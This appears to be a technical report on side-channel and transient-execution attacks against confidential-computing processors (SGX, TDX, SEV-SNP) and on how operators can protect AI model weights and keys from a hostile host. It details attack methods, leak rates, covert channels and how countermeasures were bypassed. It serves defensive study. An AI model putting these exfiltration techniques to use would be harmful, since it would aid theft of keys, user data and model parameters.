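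Clearing the buffers works only if the victim and the attacker take turns. If they run simultaneously on a core's two threads, the attacker can read the data before anything clears it. The host can prevent this with core scheduling, which lets only programs that trust each other share a core. It can also turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), the feature that gives each core two threads. In Apple's 2019 tests on its own computers, turning SMT off and clearing the buffers cut performance by as much as 40 percent. Separate cores are not always enough, since the CrossTalk attack read random numbers from a buffer that all cores share.

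Cloud companies usually leave SMT on, and CISPA points out that confidential virtual machines are meant to stay isolated even then. CISPA's StackWarp attack broke that isolation on SEV-SNP from the neighbouring thread. AMD released microcode updates against it in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News.

Other fixes leave the data in place and restrict what the core may do with them early. A barrier instruction makes the core finish earlier instructions before it starts later ones. If a programmer puts one after the check on a list's length, the core cannot read entry 5,000 of a 100-entry list while it waits for the length to arrive. A few barriers slow a program only slightly. But Load Value Injection could exploit almost any read in an enclave, so a complete defence needed a barrier after nearly every read. The researchers who discovered the attack measured a 2- to 19-fold slowdown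 from this defence.

Microcode can restrict a single instruction. Intel's fix for Downfall stops the gather instruction from passing on old data, and Intel says this can slow some programs by up to 50 percent. Fixes for the branch predictors tend to slow programs less. To block VMScape, Linux makes the core discard its predictions after a virtual machine stops and before the host's own programs run. The ETH Zurich group that found VMScape measured a slowdown of about 1 percent in common workloads. The group also measured a slowdown of up to 2.7 percent from the fix for Branch Privilege Injection on one generation of Intel processors.

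A new chip design can remove the need for such steps. 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026) reports that AMD's next processors, Zen 6, will keep branch predictions from different execution contexts apart. Linux patches that developers submitted in December 2026 confirm that these processors are immune to VMScape and need no software fix for it. But a redesign helps only customers who get the new hardware, and cloud servers typically stay in use for years.

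### Which fixes a hostile host could skip

A malicious hypervisor won't clear the buffers, so to protect a TEE, the processor must clear them itself, in microcode, before it returns control to the host. Intel's processors do this when an enclave exits. AMD took the same approach to the Transient Scheduler Attacks and says its microcode automatically protects SEV-SNP machines from the hypervisor.

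| Fix | Who applies it | Could a hostile host leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing buffers or predictions when software changes over | Operating system or hypervisor | Yes, if the step is the host's |
| Clearing when a TEE stops | Microcode | Only by running old microcode, which attestation reveals |
| Restricting one instruction, such as gather | Microcode | Same as above |
| Barriers in the TEE's program | Developer of that program | No, because removing them changes the hash in the attestation report |
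| Core scheduling | Hypervisor | Yes |
| Turning off SMT | Firmware or operating system | Yes, unless the owner checks the setting through attestation |
| New hardware | Manufacturer | Only by using an older processor, which attestation reveals |

Attestation can let an owner enforce a setting that the host controls, such as whether SMT is on. The owner of an SEV-SNP virtual machine can set a policy that prevents it from starting on a server with SMT on, and the attestation report includes the setting. SGX attestation can also reveal whether SMT is on. A host may want to leave SMT on even if it has no interest in stealing anything, because cloud companies commonly sell capacity by the thread, and turning SMT off halves the number of threads.

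The kernel inside the confidential virtual machine still has to clear the buffers when switching between its own programs, and to do so it must know whether the processor's version of VERW clears them. It gets this information from the hypervisor, which could give a false answer. AMD therefore changed the SEV-SNP firmware so that, on affected processors, it refuses to start a virtual machine whose description lists the processor as not vulnerable. The hypervisor can still report that VERW clears the buffers, so AMD tells owners to confirm this by checking the microcode version through attestation.

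### How a TEE proves that it is patched

Each updatable part of a TEE has a security version number, which the manufacturer raises when it fixes a serious flaw. The attestation report lists these numbers, and the owner's key broker can refuse to release a key if any of them is too low. For the Transient Scheduler Attacks, AMD published the lowest safe microcode version for each of 16 chip variants.

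A version number alone proves little, because a compromised old version could report a newer number. The first generations of SEV had this weakness. Shen and Qin explain that each chip had a single attestation key that never changed. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit a known flaw in it to steal the key, and then sign reports with any version number.

SEV-SNP ties the key to the version by repeatedly hashing the chip's root seed:

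seedₙ₋₁ = hash(seedₙ)

The root seed is number 255. Firmware at version 10 receives seed 10, from which it can calculate seeds 9 and 8 but not 11. On Milan, the processor builds a chain of seeds like this for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode in turn, so the final signing key depends on all three versions. AMD issues a certificate for each chip and combination of versions, and the owner checks the report's signature against that certificate. A host that goes back to old microcode can still produce a valid report, but the report shows the old version.

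Intel renews keys through trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. The TCB is the hardware and software that a TEE's security depends on. After an update, the processor derives new secrets from its new version number and uses them to obtain a new attestation certificate. Intel then publishes revised requirements, and its verification data label unpatched machines as out of date. The operator of the service that relies on the attestation still decides whether to reject those machines.

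The SGX.Fail project (2022) showed how slowly fixes can take effect. In August 2022, another team announced ÆPIC Leak, a design error that let a host read stale enclave data without transient execution. Intel had microcode ready, but the new version counts for SGX attestation only if the BIOS loads it at start-up, so users had to wait for a BIOS update from the maker of their computer or motherboard. Intel allows time for this before it marks unpatched machines as out of date, and its attestation service kept accepting machines with a publicly documented flaw during that period. SGX.Fail also extracted attestation keys from an outdated PowerDVD machine.

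Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private transactions in enclaves, was one of the services at risk. Every enclave on the network held the same master seed, which it received after passing attestation. SGX.Fail showed that someone with one vulnerable computer could join the network, extract the seed and decrypt every private transaction since the network began. After the researchers' warning, the network stopped registering new machines. But if an attacker had already copied the seed, no later update could have made the old transactions private again.

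The owner of an AI model faces the same choice. A key broker that follows the manufacturer's grace period may send the model's key to a vulnerable machine. A stricter broker can require the new version the day it is released, but then the model may not be able to run until the cloud provider updates its servers.

Even the latest version number can be misleading. Shen and Qin showed that an attacker can steal the root seed from Milan chips and then sign for any version. AMD told them it saw no need to act because the attack first requires exploiting an older, already disclosed flaw to run code on the security processor. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced versioned keys to stop an attacker who can run code on outdated firmware from passing that firmware off as up to date.

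An attacker might also replace the microcode. SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections* describes a fault Google found in how AMD processors checked the signatures on microcode updates. An administrator could use it to load malicious microcode and defeat SEV's protection. AMD has patched the fault, but owners still have no practical way to inspect an update. The Area41 conference talk *Toward Verifiable Microcode* (2026) calls microcode "security-critical but largely opaque". The speaker reconstructed the format of AMD's Zen 5 updates as a step towards letting outsiders check what an update does.

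### Making single-stepping harder

Fixing each leak separately still lets the host stop a TEE at exactly the right instruction, which is the host's most useful aid in an attack. Intel has tried to prevent this in both SGX and TDX.

Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023) designed AEX-Notify for SGX after working out why single-stepping is so reliable. Before the host resumes an enclave, it changes a marker in the page tables, which makes the processor do extra work when it fetches the next instruction. That instruction takes much longer than usual, leaving a wide window for the next timer interrupt.

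AEX-Notify closes this window by letting an enclave run its own short routine every time it resumes from an interrupt. The routine finds the memory the next instruction needs and loads it in advance. The instruction then finishes too quickly for the host to reliably time an interrupt to land just after it.

With AEX-Notify, the host can still interrupt the enclave, but usually only after the enclave has run several instructions. The host can still use page faults to learn which pages the enclave uses. Developers have to build AEX-Notify into their enclaves, and it doesn't stop attackers who sample data from the core's other thread without interrupting the victim.

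TDX needs no such change to the protected software, because the TDX module sits between the virtual machine and the host. The module measures how long the virtual machine ran before each interrupt. If the time is suspiciously short, the module runs the virtual machine for a small random number of extra instructions before returning control to the host, so the host doesn't know exactly where it stopped.

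TDXDown (2024), by Wilke and colleagues at the University of Lübeck, got around this countermeasure in two ways. The module measured time with a counter that ticks at a constant rate, whatever the core's clock speed. The researchers slowed the core down so that a single instruction took long enough to look harmless, and the countermeasure never started. Intel corrected this in a later version of the module. The second method exploited the extra instructions that the module runs as part of the countermeasure. While running them, the module left traces in the cache that the host could count, and the researchers used these counts to recover a signing key from an encryption library.

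Counting a program's instructions is less useful for a transient execution attack than stopping the program at a chosen instruction. A malicious host that knows how far the program has run still has to catch the secret while it is in a register or buffer, and a random delay makes each attempt less likely to succeed. But the host gets many attempts if the program uses the same key thousands of times.

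AMD has instead hidden some of what a host can measure after each step. Zen 5 processors can hide a confidential virtual machine's performance counters, which CounterSEVeillance relied on, but this does not prevent the host from stepping through the virtual machine's execution.

### Testing processors automatically

Manufacturers have usually learned of these flaws from researchers who studied one part of a processor at a time. The tool that found the Transient Scheduler Attacks searches more broadly. Oleksenko and colleagues write a template with the fixed steps for switching between, for example, two virtual machines, and the tool adds random instructions. It also changes page-table settings to provoke the kinds of fault that earlier attacks exploited. Each test campaign ran up to 100,000 programs with 50 different inputs each.

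The difficult part is recognising a leak, because switching between virtual machines disturbs the cache in unpredictable ways. A simple model predicts which pairs of inputs should look identical to the attacker. For each pair, the tool compares how often each measurement result occurs:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

The expected count is the average for the two inputs. A large χ² suggests that the victim's data, not just chance, affected the result. Only two false alarms passed this test in all the campaigns.

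The tool can also check whether a fix works. One fix for Meltdown removes the kernel's memory from the page tables that ordinary programs use. When the researchers only marked those pages as invalid, Meltdown still worked. Removing them stopped Meltdown, but attempts to read the missing pages still leaked old data from the buffers. The leaks ended only when the researchers also used VERW. An early Linux patch for a leak from the processor's division unit failed the tool's check because it cleared the unit at the wrong point. Linux developers nearly adopted that patch before reviewers noticed the problem.

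Such tests can find leaks but cannot show that a processor has none. When the researchers used new random programs to repeat tests that had already found a leak, the tool missed the leak 4 percent of the time. The AMD processors they tested were Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 4, and none of the tests used a confidential virtual machine. Further problems later emerged in Zen 5 and SEV-SNP.

TREVEX, which CISPA researchers published in 2026, requires even less knowledge of the processor. *New AMD Zen FPVI Variant*, an analysis of one of its findings, explains that the attacker and the victim run the same or similar instructions on the two threads of one core. Whatever hidden buffer those instructions use will then contain the victim's data, so the researchers don't have to know which buffer to look for. TREVEX found a leak in the division unit of AMD's 2017 Zen 1 processors. Xen Project's *Xen Security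 Advisory 488 v1* warns that one virtual machine might use this leak to infer another's data.

### From the 2025 fixes to SKYFALL

For its July 2025 fix for the Transient Scheduler Attacks, AMD released microcode that let the VERW instruction clear the structures involved, and asked that operating systems and hypervisors run VERW before a core goes idle and whenever they hand control to less trusted software. The microcode also cleared these structures for SEV-SNP machines. AMD warned that the fix might reduce performance, but gave no figures and left administrators to decide whether they needed it.

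*SKYFALL* exploited the failed start of a confidential virtual machine, a path that the July 2025 microcode fix for the Transient Scheduler Attacks had missed. A server with that fix would therefore have passed an owner's check for those attacks and still leaked registers to its host.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Oleksenko and colleagues report the original leaks to the manufacturers |
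| July 2025 | AMD publishes the leaks and fixes, and states that Zen 5 is not vulnerable |
| 12 August 2026 | Date of AMD's microcode against SKYFALL |
| 23 September 2026 | Microcode against the original leaks on Zen 5 reaches Linux's firmware collection |
| November 2026 | SKYFALL becomes public, and AMD plans to give server makers the platform firmware |

The Hacker News reports these August and November dates for SKYFALL. AMD supplies the platform firmware to server makers, who must turn it into BIOS updates before customers can install it, so it will reach many machines even later.

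In the same week, Zen 5 owners learned that they had needed the 2025 fix too. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD withdrew its earlier assurance and disclosed a third variant, which developers of the Xen hypervisor call TSA-Fill. Google had already protected its virtual machines from one another and the host from its guests. Customers still had to install a patched kernel to protect the programs inside each machine from one another. They then had to stop and start the machine, because an ordinary reboot would not give the kernel the new processor description it needs to turn on the fix. As of 12 November, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the third variant only in its unstable branch.

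Operators also have many other fixes to attend to. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counts more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in a single monthly round, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some had no fix yet, so an owner who refuses every machine with a known flaw may sometimes have nowhere to run a model.

### The dispute over threat models

AMD fixes leaks of protected contents but not most leaks of a program's behaviour, as its replies to SKYFALL and TDXRay showed. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a notice about the toolkit that traces such leaks on SEV-SNP, classes every technique in the toolkit as already known and outside AMD's threat model. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) responds similarly to researchers who spied on virtual machines through the features a host uses to monitor and divide cache space and memory bandwidth.

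In both notices, AMD advises programmers to write constant-time code, which performs the same steps and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. AMD has a reasonable case, because programs that share a core inevitably affect each other's speed, and removing every such effect would give up much of the performance that sharing provides. Cryptographers have also written constant-time code for years, so the encryption library in a confidential virtual machine may already resist these attacks.

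Constant-time code does not stop an attack that reads data directly. Few programs outside cryptography are written this way, and manufacturers promote confidential virtual machines partly because existing software can run in them unchanged. AMD has moved some of the protection into hardware. It says two features of Zen 5 address the leaks through ciphertext and performance counters that SNPeek demonstrated, but these features don't help owners of older processors.

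Researchers dispute AMD's judgement even when an attack falls within the company's stated threat model. AMD rated StackWarp low severity, but SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that an attacker could use it to steal keys and passwords, and that customers could no longer rely on the isolation between a virtual machine and its host.

Researchers and vendors also sometimes disagree about whether a finding is new. TREVEX found a way to inject false values into vector registers during transient execution, and first reported it as a new flaw because the method did not need the unusual inputs that an earlier attack had used. AMD replied that its 2021 description had never required those inputs, so the existing entry covered the finding. For an owner, the label matters less than whether the 2021 fixes, as developers installed them, also stop the new variant.

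AMD's advice is hard for programmers to follow in AI software. Hornetz and colleagues built a replacement tokenizer that closes, in software, the leak they found in TDX machines. But they first had to discover that a routine text-processing step was leaking the prompts, and an inference server has many other components that nobody has examined as closely.

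## How can an operator limit the damage from an unfixed leak?

A known leak can stay open for months. AMD's firmware fix for Mior dates from 12 August 2026, but The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, and fixes for embedded chips later. Until a fix arrives, the cloud provider and the model's owner can both reduce what an attacker gains from the leak. The provider's measures help against attacks by other tenants. An owner who suspects the provider can rely only on measures that run inside the TEE, that the owner can check through attestation, or that run on machines the provider does not control.

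### Keys

Changing a key frequently does not prevent its theft. At 1,000 useful bytes per second, a 32-byte key leaks in 0.032 seconds, so the owner would have to change it more than 31 times a second to replace it before all of it leaked.

Frequent changes do limit what a stolen key opens. Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations an hour and encrypts them with 32-byte keys:

| How often the key changes | Conversations one stolen key opens | Time to leak all the keys used in a day |
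|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8.76 million | 0.03 seconds |
| Every hour | 1,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| Every conversation | 1 | 13 minutes |

If the operator changes the encryption key every hour, an attacker who has access for ten minutes usually gets the key to one hour of conversations instead of a year's worth. An attacker who keeps access can collect every key, provided that each one is still exposed when the attacker gets to it. The new keys also have to be independent. If the TEE calculates each key from the previous one, or receives it encrypted under the previous one, an attacker who steals one key can use it to get the later ones.

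An operator can limit the damage by keeping long-lived keys in separate hardware. If an external key management system holds the key that encrypts the model's data key, a leak from the TEE exposes only the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a good system never releases the keys it holds and performs only a few defined operations with them, such as decryption. Similar hardware can sign for the TEE, so a long-term TLS key never enters the TEE. A host that stole the TEE's credentials could still request signatures, but only until the owner revoked its access.

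This arrangement conflicts with RAND's top two security levels, which effectively require the key management system to be inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that such a system may have to use the TEE's encrypted memory for storage, which is one of the worst places for a key if that memory leaks. A possible compromise is a second TEE that only manages keys, on a machine at the owner's premises on which the provider can't run code.

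Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key system offline, connecting it only when a TEE needs to decrypt the model, and logging every use. This helps because attestation can fail, as XCA showed by forging valid reports with Mior. An attacker with a forged report can't get the key while the system is offline, and a second request during a scheduled load would stand out in the log.

The program inside the TEE should erase the model's key as soon as it has decrypted the parameters, so an attacker who reaches the machine between loads finds no key. A hostile host can get around this by stopping the TEE before it erases the key, as the SGAxe attack did, or by restarting it to bring the key back.

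The owner can also split a key into two random-looking shares and store them on separate machines:

k = a ⊕ b

An operator can split a key k into two shares, a and b, so that each bit of k is 1 where the shares differ and 0 where they match. A leak of one share reveals nothing about k. But the TEE has to combine the shares before it can decrypt anything, so splitting protects the key only while it is stored.

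Splitting the model helps more. If four servers each hold a quarter of the parameters, the owner can encrypt each quarter with its own key and send each server only the key it needs. A leak on one server then exposes only a quarter of the model, and Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. This adds little work because AES-GCM, a common AES encryption mode, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 30 pieces anyway. The keys must go to different machines because 30 keys on one server would leak in about a second. A provider that controls all four servers can still steal all the keys.

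### Intermediate values

Data-oblivious code applies the idea of constant-time cryptography to other programs. Embedding lookup is a natural place to try this in a language model, because the model reads a table row whose address reveals the token.

Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, first confirmed the leak. They put a table of 256 rows in an SGX enclave, and an attacker on another core worked out which row the enclave had read by timing the shared last-level cache. They then compared several ways to hide the row:

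- A linear scan reads the whole table for every token and keeps only the right row, using instructions that behave the same whether or not a row matches.
- Oblivious RAM (ORAM) stores the table as a tree and reads a whole path through it for each lookup. It then gives the row a new random position, so two lookups of the same row look unrelated.
- Deep hash embedding does without a table. It feeds the token's number into a set of hash functions, and a small neural network turns the results into the embedding.

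They ran GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, inside SGX on a 256-token prompt:

| Method | Time to process the prompt | Time for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, no protection | 184 ms | 37 ms |
| Linear scan | 535 ms | 57 ms |
| ORAM, slower design | 3,356 ms | 52 ms |
| ORAM, faster design | 251 ms | 39 ms |
| Deep hash embedding | 190 ms | 39 ms |

Deep hash embedding slowed the model by only 3 to 5 percent, but it required fine-tuning the whole model. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.6 to 15.0. A linear scan needs no retraining, but it slows down as the table grows. On gpt-oss-20b, it would read about 1.2 gigabytes for every token.

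Most of the remaining work in GPT-2 is matrix multiplication, which follows the same steps for any input. The steps for choosing the most likely next token can vary with the input, so Umar and colleagues made that part oblivious, using less than 0.4 percent of the total time. Newer designs are harder to protect. Hiding which experts gpt-oss-20b uses would mean running all 32 for every token instead of four, which is eight times as much work in that part of the model. Umar and colleagues also assume that the user's device tokenizes the prompt. That would prevent the attack on tokenization in TDX machines, but few services work this way.

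Like constant-time code, oblivious code does not stop an attack such as *SKYFALL* that reads values directly. Against such attacks, the owner can only shorten how long values stay in memory, for example by deleting the KV cache when the model finishes an answer. The model must then reprocess the whole conversation when the user replies.

### Measuring what still leaks

Code that is oblivious on one processor may leak on another. Researchers at CISPA and Google built SNPeek to measure such leaks on real AMD servers running SEV-SNP. Its modified hypervisor uses page faults to stop a confidential virtual machine whenever the program inside moves to a different page. At each stop, the toolkit can record which page the program tried to access, which 64-byte cache lines it had touched, and which 16-byte blocks of encrypted memory had changed. The team left out single-stepping because it was too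 slow. A program that normally took 0.46 milliseconds took 0.56 seconds with page tracking alone and 8.67 seconds with single-stepping added.

The tester runs the program many times on known inputs and trains a classifier to tell the inputs apart using these recordings. The result is a score called the normalised advantage:

advantage = (p − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Here p is the share of guesses the attacker gets right with the recordings, and b is the share the attacker would get right without them. A score of 0 means the recordings add nothing, and 1 means the attacker is always right. Subtracting b matters when some inputs are common. If 60 percent of visits go to one website, an attacker who always guesses that site is right 60 percent of the time without any leak.

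One test used a database of 1,000 entries where the entry a user looked up had to stay secret, much as the embedding a model reads has to stay secret. A classifier had to distinguish ten lookups of the first entry from nine lookups of the first entry followed by one of the last.

| Defence | Advantage from page accesses | Advantage with ciphertext changes added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scan | 0.03 | 0.80 |
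| ORAM from the messaging app Signal | 0.03 | 0.32 |

An advantage of 0.80 means that the attacker guesses right 90 percent of the time. Both defences hid the addresses well but failed because SEV-SNP's ciphertext repeats, the weakness that HyperTheft also exploits. Signal designed its ORAM for SGX, which does not have this weakness in the same form. The result therefore suggests that a company could lose much of its protection by moving an oblivious program from SGX to SEV-SNP, but it doesn't show a flaw in Signal's service.

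The team also tested a cheaper defence that adds random dummy entries. Their example program counts how many people reported each web address and then goes through the list of distinct addresses. The host can count the steps and tell whether one person's address was new to the list, which gave the attacker a perfect score of 1. Adding about 200 fake addresses on average, with the exact number random, hides the true count. If the attacker sees only that count, the chance of guessing correctly between two equally likely addresses is at most about:

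0.5 + (e^0.1 − 1) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.526

In the tests, enough dummies brought the attacker's score close to the theoretical limit for this part of the program. The dummies did not protect the earlier part, which adds each report to the list, because the pattern of page accesses there still revealed the address.

If an owner lets outsiders run code in the TEE, that code can leak secrets to the host quickly. SNPeek demonstrates a covert channel that carried 497 kilobits per second. The paper studies a Google advertising system that lets advertisers run their own functions on private data, inside a sandbox that restricts logging and other ways to send data out. A malicious function can write to one of 256 blocks in a page of memory, chosen by the value of a secret byte. The host sees which block's ciphertext changed and so learns the byte. In a test, the channel sent 48 bytes 100 times without an error.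 The paper also confirms that a similar channel works with 256 separate pages, and AMD's ciphertext hiding would not prevent this version.

An owner should keep customers' plug-ins, and any code the model writes and runs, out of the TEE that holds the model's parameters. SNPeek does not test for transient execution attacks, so a program that scores zero may still be vulnerable to them.

### Parameters

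Renting a whole server keeps other tenants away from the model, so they can't attack it with VMScape. Kaspersky considers VMScape a realistic threat because it starts from a neighbouring virtual machine. Renting the whole server does little against a hostile host, because the hypervisor can run an attack like CISPA's StackWarp on the neighbouring thread even if the server has no other customers. The model's owner can't use attestation to check what else is running on the machine.

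Some settings can restrict the host itself. PowerHooK, for example, needs the processor's power readings, and AMD says SEV-SNP has an option to deny them to the hypervisor. The owner has to be able to confirm such a setting through attestation, because a hostile host would otherwise leave it off.

Limiting how long one host can observe the same data protects parameters better than keys. At 1,000 bytes per second, a host that has the model for a day can read 86 megabytes, less than a hundredth of a percent of a one-terabyte model. If the owner moves the model to an unrelated provider each day, no provider gets much of it. Moving it between one provider's servers achieves little, because the provider can combine the data leaked on each server. Every move also brings the key to another machine, whose host can steal it in 0.032 seconds. An owner is therefore usually better off using few machines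 and loading the model rarely.

A key broker outside the provider's control can enforce that. If the parameters pass through the CPU only during loading, the most that one server can leak is:

leakage rate × length of a load × number of loads

If a server leaks 1,000 bytes per second during two ten-minute loads a week, it leaks at most 62 megabytes of parameters a year. A hostile host can pause the TEE to make a load last longer, so the broker should also require the TEE to send a signed message within, say, 15 minutes to confirm that loading has finished. If no message arrives, the broker can refuse further keys and alert the owner, but it cannot take back the key it has already sent or make the host release a paused TEE.

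Abnormal interruptions are another warning sign. SNPeek's page tracking made a program about 1,200 times slower, and AEX-Notify lets an SGX enclave run code after each interruption, so the enclave could count them. Brown and colleagues note that unusual activity is easier to spot on an inference server because it does one predictable job, but that its workload still varies enough to hide an attack. A careful host can also make its interruptions harder to notice by limiting them to a few milliseconds of important work.

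Monitoring software on the host is useless if the host is the attacker, and software in the TEE can't raise an alarm while the host keeps the TEE paused. The owner can have the TEE send a signed message every second and treat a missing message as an alarm. In one second without a message, a leak of 1,000 bytes per second could expose 31 keys, but only a billionth of a one-terabyte model.

Limiting outgoing network traffic would hardly affect a leak this slow, although Brown and colleagues call it one of the simplest and most effective defences against theft over a network. The 86 megabytes leaked each day would go unnoticed among a busy service's answers, and a dishonest provider could send them over a network that the owner doesn't monitor. RAND's argument that a model's size makes copying easier to monitor is therefore weaker for a side channel than for a bulk download.

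### Altering the parameters

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing a model's parameters to make them harder to steal or to make a theft easier to trace. In the first, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 100 million tokens with a penalty for similarities between the rows of each parameter matrix, because rows that look unrelated are harder to compress. The compressed model became only 3 to 10 percent larger, which would lengthen the 188-day theft in their text-only example by at most 19 days. The penalty does nothing against an ordinary side channel, and would only slightly slow a program inside the TEE that compressed the model before sending it through a covert channel.

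Moving the parameters is more relevant to a slow leak. The attention stage of each layer uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and the result depends only on their product. The owner can regularly choose a new random matrix O and change both:

W_Q′ = O⁻ᵀ W_Q

W_K′ = O W_K

W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ W_K

The model behaves exactly as before, but fragments that an attacker captures before a change no longer fit those captured afterwards.

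Brown and colleagues also found a way around this defence. Because the product stays the same, an attacker can use it to convert any version of the matrices into a standard form. They converted one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, inserted it into a smaller model, and recovered useful parameters after a few dozen training steps. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

The attack starts from complete matrices, which a slow leak may not reveal before they change. At 1,000 bytes per second, two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers take 19 hours to leak, so an attacker would get only part of each if they changed every hour. But one column from each matrix, captured in the same hour, is enough to calculate one entry of the matrices' product, which stays the same. An attacker who could choose addresses could read about 220 columns of each matrix per hour and calculate the whole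 product in about two weeks. Hourly changes would therefore make this part of the theft about 19 times slower.

Even that benefit is smaller if the CPU's TEE makes the changes, because the parameters pass through its caches again each time, giving an attacker more chances to read them. A hostile host can also pause the TEE to delay the next change.

A watermark helps only after a theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in randomly chosen parameters of one layer, which took a tenth of a second on an A100 GPU. Such a message can record when and where a copy was in use. The researchers could still read all of it after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

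If each server's copy of the model had a different mark, the owner could use the mark in a stolen copy to identify which server leaked. This would help with a side channel, which may leave no other trace. A thief who steals a key and decrypts the stored model gets whatever mark the stored copy has, so the owner would need to store a separately marked and encrypted copy for each server. If the thief instead combined parameters from many servers, a mark in a single layer might be unreadable or point to only one of them.
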